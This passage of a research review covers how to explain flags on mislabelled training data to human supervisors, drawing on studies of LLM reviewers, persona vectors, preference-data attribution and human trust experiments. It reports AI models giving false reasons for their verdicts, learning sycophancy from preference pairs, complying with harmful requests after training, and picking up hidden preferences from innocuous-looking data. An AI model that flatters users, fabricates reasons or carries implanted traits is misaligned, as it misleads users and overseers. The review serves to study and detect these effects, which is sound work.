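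Together they detected 1,309 bugs. Two language models then compared each reason with the real defect, and a third decided the cases where their results differed. By this classification, 94% of the reasons identified the defect, and 50 described a defect that did not exist. Most of the remaining reasons were vague. A human reviewer confirmed that 48 of the 50 reasons were false.

In one case, the specification required all changes of state to follow the clock, but the module could reset at any moment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged the module as buggy but attributed the bug to a different line, which was legal. An engineer who trusted their explanations would have rewritten that line and left the bug in place. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3, flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them.

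The 94% covers only correct detections. The models also rejected correct modules 325 times, usually citing a misunderstood language rule or a requirement that was not in the specification. With these included, about 76% of flags identified a real defect, and only 58% for GPT-4.1. Half of the modules in the test had bugs, so these percentages would probably be lower in a typical training set.

By default, the models gave the verdict before the reason. Unless a model reasons before it starts its answer, a reason written after the verdict can't have influenced it, so it can't be a faithful explanation. In 15 answers the reason contradicted the verdict. One model accepted a module and then explained why the module was buggy.

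Mahmud studied the order of reason and verdict more closely in three of the weaker reviewers. Putting the reason first raised their accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average, and also asking them to trace the code step by step brought the gain to about 13 points. Asking for the same trace after the verdict did not help. The gain came mostly from fewer false alarms, but GPT-4.1 mini missed 14% of the bugs, up from 2.6%. A reason that comes first can affect the verdict, but this doesn't guarantee that it did.

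False reasons would be harder to catch for labels than for code, because a simulator can demonstrate a bug, whereas a dispute over a label may have no comparable test. A false reason also does less harm to the flagged example, because correcting a wrong label fixes it whatever the reason was. The harm is more likely to come when the supervisor looks for similar errors. If a tool correctly flags one of the tobacco companies' memos labelled "letter", but gives poor scan quality as the reason, the supervisor might correct that label, then search the dataset for bad scans and miss the thousands of other mislabelled memos.

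## Explaining flags in the training data of language models

Language models learn from data that often has no single correct label. Developers train them on documents, example conversations, and *preference pairs*. A preference pair contains a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person or another model preferred.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for its opinion of a short story. One answer praises the story warmly, and the other points out that the ending is rushed. An annotator intentionally chooses the praise, perhaps because they liked that answer better. A supervisor might still want to know about the pair, since a model trained on thousands of similar pairs could become *sycophantic*, flattering users or agreeing with them even when this makes its answers less accurate.

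The margin doesn't help here. Developers often train a *reward model* to score answers, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that an annotator prefers the first:

P(praise preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.2 − 0.4)) ≈ 0.69

Here the praise scores 1.2 and the criticism 0.4. The annotator chose the praise, as the model predicted, so the margin is zero. If another annotator had chosen the criticism, the margin would have been 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38, and the more honest choice would have been flagged at a threshold of 0.2. As with the tobacco companies' memos, a model that has learned a common bias flags the exceptions to it.

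A flag for sycophancy is a prediction that training on the example will change the model's behaviour. Most supervisors can tell whether an answer flatters the user, but they cannot judge that prediction by reading the answer.

### Directions for traits

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which represent a trait as a direction in a model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describe the method, which runs roughly as follows:

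1. Start with a written description of the trait. Prompt the model to show the trait in some answers and suppress it in others.
2. Record the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that represent the text at a given layer.
3. Average the activations for each group of answers and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the trait's direction.
4. Add the direction to the model's activations as it writes. If the direction is right, the trait becomes stronger, and subtracting it makes the trait weaker.

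Chen and colleagues found directions for "evil", sycophancy and hallucination. These directions predicted how a model's personality would shift after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller dataset.

To score a training example, the tool compares its answer with the one the model would have given anyway:

score = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

Here *v* is the direction and *a* is the average activation. For example, a direction might have only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8). If the praise has activations of (2.0, 1.5) and the model's own answer has (1.0, 0.5), the score is 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4. If the model already flatters users, its own answer might have activations of (1.9, 1.4), and the score would fall to 0.14 because the model has little left to learn from the praise, even though the praise is just as flattering.

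A faithful explanation of the first score would be "this answer is further in the direction of flattery than the model's own". "This sample pushes the model towards flattery" is easier to understand, but it goes beyond what the score measures. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score is a rough approximation to influence. The derivation replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignores how a parameter change that suits one input affects another.

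They also tested the forecast by fine-tuning models on four datasets in which half the examples had faults such as harmful medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole dataset.

The scores worked best when the bad examples resembled the test questions. For mathematical mistakes, a simpler version that ignores the model's own answer sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. The researchers' own method, which calculates influence on the direction instead of on one output, was more reliable but much slower. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the difference in activations and 57 for the simpler version.

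The simpler version did well on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the simpler version ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

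A direction's name can suggest more than the direction measures. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two sets of training texts that implanted the same seven false facts in different ways. Of eight trait directions, only sycophancy separated the two sets on every fact, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers consider sycophancy the hardest trait to interpret as a clean signal of the misalignment they were studying, and they would not expect the same result from texts written differently. A supervisor who sees the label "sycophancy" should therefore also see the flagged answer and examples that score high and low on that direction.

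All these experiments measured the behaviour of models. They did not test whether a supervisor who sees such a flag makes better decisions.

### Influence on human preferences

Researchers can also define an unwanted trait through examples of good behaviour. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained a reward model on preference pairs and estimated how each pair affected the model's loss on a small set of trusted pairs. A pair is suspicious if it increases that loss. The method finds pairs that reward length when the trusted set contains helpful answers that are also short, and pairs that reward sycophancy when the set contains helpful answers that don't flatter the user.

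Min and colleagues planted both biases in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful answer in each pair. They flipped 6.56% of the choices to favour long answers in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones in another. The probability that a biased pair scored higher than an unbiased one was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, where 0.5 is chance. Other methods of ranking the pairs reached about 0.6.

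A figure of 0.711 still allows many false alarms when biased pairs are rare. For instance, it is consistent with a threshold that catches 60% of the biased pairs and wrongly flags 30% of the others. With 4.17% of pairs biased, only about 8 in every 100 flags would then be correct. Supervisors would do better to start at the top of the ranking.

The researchers did this with the original dataset, before any flipping. They took the 100 pairs that did most harm according to the trusted set of short answers, and asked people to judge them alongside 100 random pairs:

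| Pairs | Recorded choice wrong | Recorded choice right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The flags were worth checking, although more than half did not lead to a correction. The survey had people assess the flags but did not measure whether an explanation helped anyone review them.

An explanation of one of these flags has to mention the trusted set, because the same pair could look harmful with one set and useful with another. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough to detect the bias, so whoever picks them largely decides what counts as biased. The trusted pairs also need to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, the figure fell from 0.80 to 0.62.

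The same scores might help a less expert annotator change a habit. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who had judged 432 pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who had judged 8,218. Alice and Bob weighted an answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and length differently. Alice's weight for length was −0.33, so if two answers differed only in length, by three points, she would prefer the shorter one by 0.99. If Bob liked long answers, he would choose the longer one.

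The method identified which of Bob's choices helped or harmed a reward model's predictions of Alice's choices. An algorithm then adjusted Bob's weights to separate the two groups. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%.

An explanation for a real Bob might be "you often chose the longer answer where the expert preferred the shorter one". That would be more useful than a list of separate mistakes, because he could apply it to new pairs. But the simulated Bob was a set of four weights, and he accepted every adjustment. Min and colleagues point out that real annotators would probably study only a few of the most influential examples, and call for experiments with people.

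### What a dataset rewards, in words

Some methods describe the habits of a whole dataset without a list of traits to look for. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) summarised preferences as written principles. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences with a different method:

1. Turn both answers in each pair into vectors and subtract one from the other.
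2. Train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks these differences down into recurring features. Theirs had 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and have it describe the difference. Keep the description only if it also fits other pairs.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

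The resulting descriptions are easy for a lay reader to understand:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (users compare chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Anthropic-HH | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
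| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena users often voted for an unsafe answer over one that correctly refused. A supervisor reading one pair at a time could miss this pattern, but the effect of refusals on votes revealed it. After Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and it did no worse on other tests. Guessing would score 25% on the safety test.

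The figure for sustainability is easier to misread as a dislike of environmentalism, though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. The description was accurate, but a supervisor would need to see some of the prompts to understand it. A model trained on these pairs might learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant.

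Movva and colleagues checked their descriptions against annotators' written reasons for 5,000 choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of these reasons matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three machine-learning researchers also reviewed 47 features and rated all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. No lay supervisors took part, and the reviewers did not use the descriptions to correct anything.

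These descriptions show what annotators favoured, which may differ from what a model learns. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a language model's activations and grouped the features into broader concepts. They compared how often each concept appeared in the preferred and rejected answers of Dolci, a large public dataset of preference pairs. To test whether the differences predicted behaviour, they trained the model with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

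For concepts across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how the model's answers changed, compared with 58% for concepts tied to a particular kind of prompt. Many of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to have much effect.

The narrower predictions are still useful, because context often determines whether a trait is unwanted. More refusals may be good for dangerous requests but bad for ordinary requests for advice. Bhalla and colleagues found that Dolci contained examples that taught compliance with unsafe requests. They found that the trained model scored lower on safety and more readily accepted the premises of speculative physics questions.

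Their interactive viewer shows the concepts alongside typical prompts and answers, so a supervisor could move from a summary to the examples behind it. Their evidence that the summaries are right comes from trained models. They don't report how well users of the viewer understood the summaries.

### When no example is responsible

Flags on single examples are useful only if a limited number of examples cause the problem. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes such a case. After DPO, the language model OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. Goodfire compared the change in the model's activations with the difference between the two answers in each training pair. Retraining without the 30,000 pairs that matched best reduced the behaviour by 63%.

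Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried the same method on a different problem in OLMo 3. They asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards. Removing as many as 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 training pairs did not reduce the rate of switching.

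The preference pairs did not obviously reward giving in to the user. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those pairs both answers did what the user asked. Preferred answers were no more likely than rejected ones to agree with the user.

The cause was that, in much of the dataset, a large model had written all the preferred answers and a small model all the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer under pressure. A model trained on these pairs alone did so 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

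A supervisor who saw one of these pairs flagged "teaches sycophancy" would probably dismiss the flag, with good reason, since almost any other pair would have had the same effect. A random sample of 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect. A record of which models wrote the answers, and how often each model gives way, would explain the problem much better. It would also suggest choosing models with similar rates as a remedy.

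Other attempts to remove broad behaviours have had similar trouble. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that several filtering methods, including one in which a language model read every document, often did worse than removing examples at random. Kowal and colleagues succeeded mostly on datasets with a clearly bad half, which may make flags on single examples look more useful than they would be in ordinary training data.

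### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is the extreme case. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may now answer "cat".

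One of the training examples might read "845, 778, 982". A tool could correctly flag it as likely to teach a love of cats, but the supervisor would find nothing in it to confirm or reject the flag. Showing similar examples or highlighting some of the numbers wouldn't help. A written explanation would have to use information from outside the example, such as a record of the instructions given to the teacher model.

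The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used *LoRA*, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. Before training, their model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about a favourite animal. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the share was 50.4% with one size of add-on, but only 10.3% with a much larger one. With the smaller add-on, it fell to 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that the model had seen during training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The same example can therefore be harmful or harmless depending on how someone later trains and uses the model, which a supervisor looking at the data can't know.

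Ordinary text can also carry a hidden preference. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned a model on 8,747 examples that seemed unrelated to Ronald Reagan. The share of answers that named him as a favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%. People and language models had screened the examples and removed any that looked related, so the result shows that a dataset can pass a careful reading and still change a model drastically. Because of that screening, it is not a fair test of how well reviewers find hidden preferences. A supervisor who sampled a hundred of these examples would probably trust the dataset more afterwards.

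Wang and colleagues tried to predict such changes without training. They averaged the model's activations over the dataset, added that average to its activations while it answered questions about its favourites, and looked for a shift in its answers. Keyword searches and a check by GPT-4o had found nothing. Their method predicted 25.8% for pandas, close to the actual 30.0%. It predicted a rise to only 22.0% for Reagan, and a rise from 75.8% to 83.0% for New York City, where the real figure fell to 3.4%.

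A prediction like this could give a supervisor reason to hold back a dataset and test it in a small training run. The supervisor can't use it to identify which examples to remove, a problem Wang and colleagues leave for later work.

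## What supervisors understand and do when a flag is explained

The closest direct test of explained flags on people used faulty spreadsheet formulas rather than training labels. In *Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2023) gave 120 regular spreadsheet users a sheet with three faulty formulas, all highlighted by a machine-learning tool, and asked them to write down what was wrong with each. One formula should have added up rows 8 to 31 but stopped at row 30. Spreadsheet users resemble supervisors of training data in that they know what the data is for and usually have no training in software.

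Each participant saw one of four explanations. The first was only a score, such as 80.92% suspicious. The second was a bar chart of the three features that most influenced the tool, according to LIME. The third described the same three features in sentences the researchers had written in advance, such as "There is an unusual number of references in this formula." The fourth was a reason the researchers wrote for that particular formula, such as "The reference to cell G31 is missing in this formula."

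Two researchers, who did not know which explanation each person had seen, scored the descriptions from 0 (wrong, or no fault found) to 2 (fully right). The participants then rated the tool and its explanations from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Description of the fault (0–2) | "I understand why the cells were marked" | Trust in the explanations | Trust in the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 1.40 | 3.03 | 3.50 | 3.57 |
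| Feature chart | 1.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 | 3.87 |
| Templated text | 1.58 | 4.20 | 4.07 | 4.23 |
| Human-written reason | 1.83 | 4.57 | 4.47 | 4.27 |

The people who saw the chart described the faults worst, and some of them misread the bars. Yet they felt they understood the flags better than people who had seen only a score. They also trusted the explanations exactly as much as people who had read the text, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem with the chart.

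The differences in comprehension are less certain than the averages suggest. The human-written reason did better than the chart on all three formulas, though one of those differences was significant only by a looser statistical standard. It did significantly better than the bare score on only one formula. The templated text did better than the chart on the most complicated formula, but not significantly better than the bare score on any.

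The human-written reason also had an advantage because it told people the answer. Mukhtar and colleagues found that nobody had simply copied it, but a person can reword "the reference to G31 is missing" without understanding much. This reason earned the most trust in the tool, even though it did not faithfully explain the flag. The researchers wrote it from their own knowledge of the fault, without using the classifier's score.

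Every flag in this experiment was correct, so the participants who trusted the tool more were right to do so. But the results can't show whether they would have trusted a less accurate tool less. The researchers mention that a clearer explanation might help people see that a wrongly flagged formula is fine, or might lead them to "fix" it.

### Errors that nobody flagged

In an earlier experiment, the same team tested what happens when the tool misses faults, using flags without explanations. Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Spreadsheet Debugging*, asked 59 people to find nine faulty formulas. One group worked without the tool and found 5.60 on average. A second group had the tool, which highlighted four of the nine, and found only 4.05. Almost everyone in this group found exactly the four highlighted faults and then stopped.

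A third group had the same tool and a prominent warning. Before starting, they ticked a box to acknowledge that the tool detected only certain types of fault, and when they clicked "Finish" a message repeated this and gave them the option to keep looking. They found 6.26 faults, significantly more than the second group but not significantly more than the people with no tool. Both groups with the tool had read in its manual that it might miss faults, so evidently the information also had to appear when people were about to stop.

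A warning would be less useful with training data. A careful person can read the spreadsheet's 50 formulas in a few minutes, but nobody who has checked the flagged items in a collection of 400,000 tobacco-company documents will go on to read the rest. The supervisor would also need a manageable sample of unflagged examples.

### Help that depends on the model being right

The spreadsheet experiments included no false alarms, so evidence on what people do with bad advice has to come from studies in which a machine suggests an answer and a person checks it.

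In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a language model labelled texts and explained each label. A second model, the *verifier*, used features of the text, the label and the explanation to estimate how likely each label was to be right. People then relabelled the texts whose labels were rated least likely to be right. Some saw only the text, some also saw the language model's label, and others saw the text, the label and the explanation.

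According to a summary by Megagon Labs, which ran the study, people were more accurate at natural language inference with the label and explanation than with the label alone or with no help. In the other task, identifying a text's stance, the three groups did not differ significantly.

The average combines two opposite effects. People did better the more help they had when the language model was right. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation neither helped them notice the error nor misled them further.

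The value of such help therefore depends on how often the language model is right about the texts people see. Suppose, with invented figures, that the label and explanation raise people's accuracy by 10 percentage points when the model is right and lower it by 15 when it is wrong. If 70% of the labels under review are right, the help raises overall accuracy by (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 15) = 2.5 points. If a better verifier selects a batch in which only 40% are right, the same help lowers accuracy by (0.6 × 15) − (0.4 × 10) = 5 points. Showing people an argument for the selected labels therefore becomes riskier as the tool gets better at finding wrong ones.

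The participants in this study read an argument for the label under review, but a supervisor who reviews a flag usually sees an argument against it. For the doubtful digit, the participants would read a case for the recorded "1", while CINCER and similar tools would show the supervisor a case for changing it to "7". If people are equally easy to persuade in both situations, bad explanations would make them keep wrong labels in the first and change correct ones in the second.

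### Correcting too little and too much

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured undercorrection and overcorrection separately in a much larger experiment. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves, so they could control which were wrong.

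Everyone saw ten tables, and the last seven counted towards the results. Four of these had a wrong figure and three had a correct one. Undercorrection was the share of wrong figures a person accepted, and overcorrection was the share of correct figures they rejected. Someone who accepted two of the wrong figures and rejected one of the correct ones would have 50% undercorrection, 33% overcorrection and 57% accuracy (four of seven judgements right).

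Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and this extra work made them reject fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but there was no difference in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics.

People's attitudes to AI predicted their accuracy better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had filled in a questionnaire about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones rejected more figures, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall, while those who liked AI more let more errors through. The mix of figures probably helped the sceptics, because more than half of the figures that counted were wrong, which favoured anyone inclined to reject. If few had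 been wrong, rejecting correct figures would have lowered the sceptics' accuracy more.

Beck and colleagues also tested two other changes, and neither made a clear difference. They made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, to see whether first impressions lasted, and they offered some participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

The type of error mattered far more than any of these conditions. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the written rules about which emissions count. Accuracy was 21% on one table where the figure was right but recognising this required specialist knowledge. Explanations may help most in cases like these, since they could state the rule that applies. Beck and colleagues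 did not explain individual figures, so their experiment can't test this.

In this experiment the AI supplied the figure, and people who deferred to it corrected too little. When a tool flags a label that a person supplied, deferring to the tool means changing the label, so the same trust would lead people to correct too much. A sceptic might dismiss correct flags and leave wrong labels in place, so the experiment does not show that sceptics make the best supervisors for flagged labels.

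The effect of extra work depends on which answer the screen makes harder to give. Keeping a label usually takes one click, while changing it means choosing or typing another, which should encourage undercorrection. In the trial at the University of Trento, students who rejected the model's label had to answer an extra question, yet they still rejected most of the labels they were asked about. People are apparently willing to answer an extra question when they feel sure of where they were.

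### Reasons for and against

Language models were more critical of a written reason when they saw it beside competing ones, and people may also be harder to persuade when they see both sides. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on people.

They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily check the answer for themselves. They therefore gave high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

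| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |

People who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation. People who read the one-sided argument accepted wrong answers most often, yet that argument was rated the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. A different model had written it afterwards, so it couldn't have been a faithful account.

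Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and the model's own reasoning persuade people without informing them, but their figures are slightly more favourable to both. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 4. The full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who read it judged answers accurately 60.4% of the time, the same rate as people who read two-sided arguments. The researchers' main measure, *false trust*, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided argument and 40.9% for arguments on both sides.

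The differences could also be partly luck. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. If the judgements were independent, a gap as large as the one between 58.0% and 46.9% would arise by chance about one time in nine.

The effect of the two-sided arguments also depended on how much people already knew. On problems that people said they might solve given more time, readers of the arguments judged 64.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 47.4% for people who saw only the answer. On problems where people said they knew the answer immediately, readers of the arguments did worse, at 61.5% compared with 80.0%. Such cases were presumably rare, because the researchers had picked problems beyond most participants' reach. It seems plausible that a supervisor would gain nothing from a debate about a digit that is obviously a "7", but might gain something from one about whether a page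 is a letter or a memo.

The best kind of reason may also depend on how accurate the flags are. Suppose that supervisors accepted flags at the same rates as these participants accepted answers. With one-sided reasons, they would wrongly accept 58% of false alarms and wrongly reject 26% of correct flags. With two-sided reasons, the figures would be about 47% and 32%. Applied to two of the datasets that Northcutt and colleagues audited, these rates give:

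| Dataset | Share of flags that were correct | Mistakes per 100 flags, one-sided reasons | Mistakes per 100 flags, two-sided reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 26% | 50 | 43 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 88% | 30 | 34 |

The two kinds of reason would do equally well when about 64% of flags are correct. The exact numbers are unreliable here because they come from people judging answers to exam problems rather than labels, but any explanation that makes people more cautious would produce the same pattern. Caution helps people keep correct labels when most flags are false alarms, but makes them miss corrections when most flags are right. The designer often doesn't know which situation applies before the review begins.

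### Trust in a poor model and a better one

Unlike these experiments, *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) varied the quality of the model to see whether trust changed with it. In *active learning*, a model selects the examples it is least certain about for a person to label. In this study, 36 crowd workers read census details such as people's age, occupation and education, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year.

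Every worker taught two models, in random order. One had started with only two labelled examples and was little better than guessing. The other had already learned from about 200 more and was right about 80% of the time. One group of twelve workers gave labels without help, another saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that had contributed most to it. After 20 questions from each model, they rated their trust in using it and the mental effort of the task, both from 1 to 5:

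| Measure | No help | Prediction | Prediction and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the poor model | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Agreement with the better model | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Trust in the poor model | 3.14 | 2.80 | 2.42 |
| Trust in the better model | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.99 |
| Effort with the poor model | 4.08 | 3.29 | 2.91 |
| Effort with the better model | 4.04 | 3.21 | 3.00 |

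Only the workers who saw the chart trusted the better model more than the poor one; seeing the prediction alone did not have this effect. These workers trusted the better model about as much as workers with no help did, so the chart mainly lowered their trust in the poor one. This distrust was justified, and it fits Teso and colleagues' claim that an explanation lets people reject trust.

The workers who saw the chart rated the poor model as less trustworthy, yet they agreed with it more often than anyone else did, and significantly more often than workers with no help. Ghai and colleagues call this *anchoring*, meaning that people stay close to the model's answer once they have seen it. The workers' labels were not significantly less accurate as a result. Accuracy with the poor model was 63.3% with the chart and 66.7% without help, but groups of twelve are too small to rule out a modest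 loss.

The lower effort may be part of the reason. Workers found it easier to judge a prediction than to come up with their own answer, even with extra questions to consider. But they were less satisfied. With the poor model, satisfaction was 4.14 for workers who had no help and 3.15 for those who saw the chart. The researchers suspect that seeing the model's poor reasoning frustrated workers.

Two differences could explain why a bar chart succeeded here after being the least successful explanation in the spreadsheet experiment. Most people have opinions about how education and occupation affect income, but few have any about the number of cells in a calculation. One worker sensibly challenged the model's logic, asking how private employment could be enough to push someone into the higher bracket. The model was also simple enough for the bars to show its actual weights, whereas LIME only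 approximates a more complex model. The chart still confused some people. One worker overlooked the bar representing the fact that most people earn less than $80,000, and complained that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000".

The workers with the chart also rated the model's reasons, and on average they gave higher ratings when the prediction was correct. This also tended to hold among the predictions they had rejected, although the result was weaker. A supervisor who rejects a flag but finds its reason sensible may be less sure than the rejection suggests, and that example might deserve a second look.

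### What practitioners ask for

Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and human resources. Four used machine-learning systems and six built them. None had heard of *training data attribution*, the term for explaining a model's behaviour through its training examples.

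The users struggled most to know when to trust the system. One used a chatbot to learn about unfamiliar subjects, but pointed out that they couldn't tell whether its answers on those subjects were right. Users showed little interest in training data itself. A doctor was curious about it but called it a luxury that took time, and described going back and forth with a system as "absolutely unrealistic".

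The same doctor had seen software that highlights regions of a chest image to explain a diagnosis. Highlights over the lower lungs might support a diagnosis of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, without showing why it wasn't fluid around the lung. The doctor wanted to see similar cases to judge how far to trust the prediction. Both remarks support showing examples of the recorded label beside examples of the proposed one, as long as the supervisor can understand the display quickly.

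Developers cared much more about the data. Most of their work was preparing it, and they saw poor data as a common cause of model failures. One doubted that a single training example would reveal much in a large dataset and would have preferred to see a group of relevant examples.

*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* followed up the interviews with a survey of 31 developers, who tried a mock-up of a debugging tool. The tool showed them a mistake by a bird classifier or a credit-scoring model and let them choose how many training examples to see, from one to ten. They clearly preferred ten, but disagreed on whether the tool should choose examples by the effect of removing them, relabelling them or giving them more weight. CINCER, which shows a single counter-example, would not suit most of these developers.

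People's requests are only a rough guide to what helps them. Ten was the largest number of examples they could choose, and looking at more examples takes little effort in a mock-up with two tasks. The high-school graduates accepted the most wrong answers with the explanation they rated highest. The researchers also interviewed only a few people, whom they had found through their own contacts.

### What this implies for a review screen

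No experiment described here tested a complete screen for reviewing flagged labels, so any design is an inference from separate results. For the doubtful digit recorded as "1", a reasonable version might work like this:

1. The screen shows the image alone and asks which digit it is. People who answer before they see a suggestion can't be anchored by it.
2. It then shows the recorded "1" and the classifier's "7" with equal prominence, each beside a similar earlier image. A short sentence gives the reason for the flag and the best reason to doubt it, and the screen indicates which image contributed to the flag.
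3. The supervisor chooses "1", "7", another digit or "can't tell", each with a single tap.
4. After a batch, the screen reminds the supervisor that the tool misses errors, and offers a few unflagged images to check.

The first step takes the most effort. The workers in active learning found it harder to produce a label than to judge one, and the students in Trento ignored more than half of their challenges even when they only had to answer yes or no. This step makes sense for a paid annotator or for labels with serious consequences. For someone answering on a phone between lectures, skipping it and accepting some anchoring would probably be better.

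The second step should suit the supervisor. A doctor may have time for one pair of images, while a developer might want ten of each. Text is safer than a chart of features unless the supervisor understands the features. If the supervisor can recognise the digit immediately, the screen could show the reasons only on request.

Equal effort in the third step is easy to arrange when people are choosing among ten digits, but impossible for a transcription, which someone has to type. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person decide whether a value is wrong and another supply the correct one. The first person then can't avoid typing by letting an error pass.

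Such a screen would need its own test, this time including false alarms. Researchers could mix correctly labelled images among the flagged ones, give different supervisors different versions of the screen, and count how many correct labels they change and how many wrong ones they leave. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in accepted false alarms like that from 58% to 47%, they would need roughly 320 judgements of false alarms for each version, and more if each supervisor tends to repeat the same mistake.

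## How explanations and reviewing change trust in the data and the model

A supervisor who has reviewed a batch of flagged examples has probably formed an opinion of the whole dataset and of the classifier trained on it. Researchers have mostly studied such opinions in simpler situations, where people see a sample of labels, read about the data, or correct a system's mistakes.

### A sample of the labels

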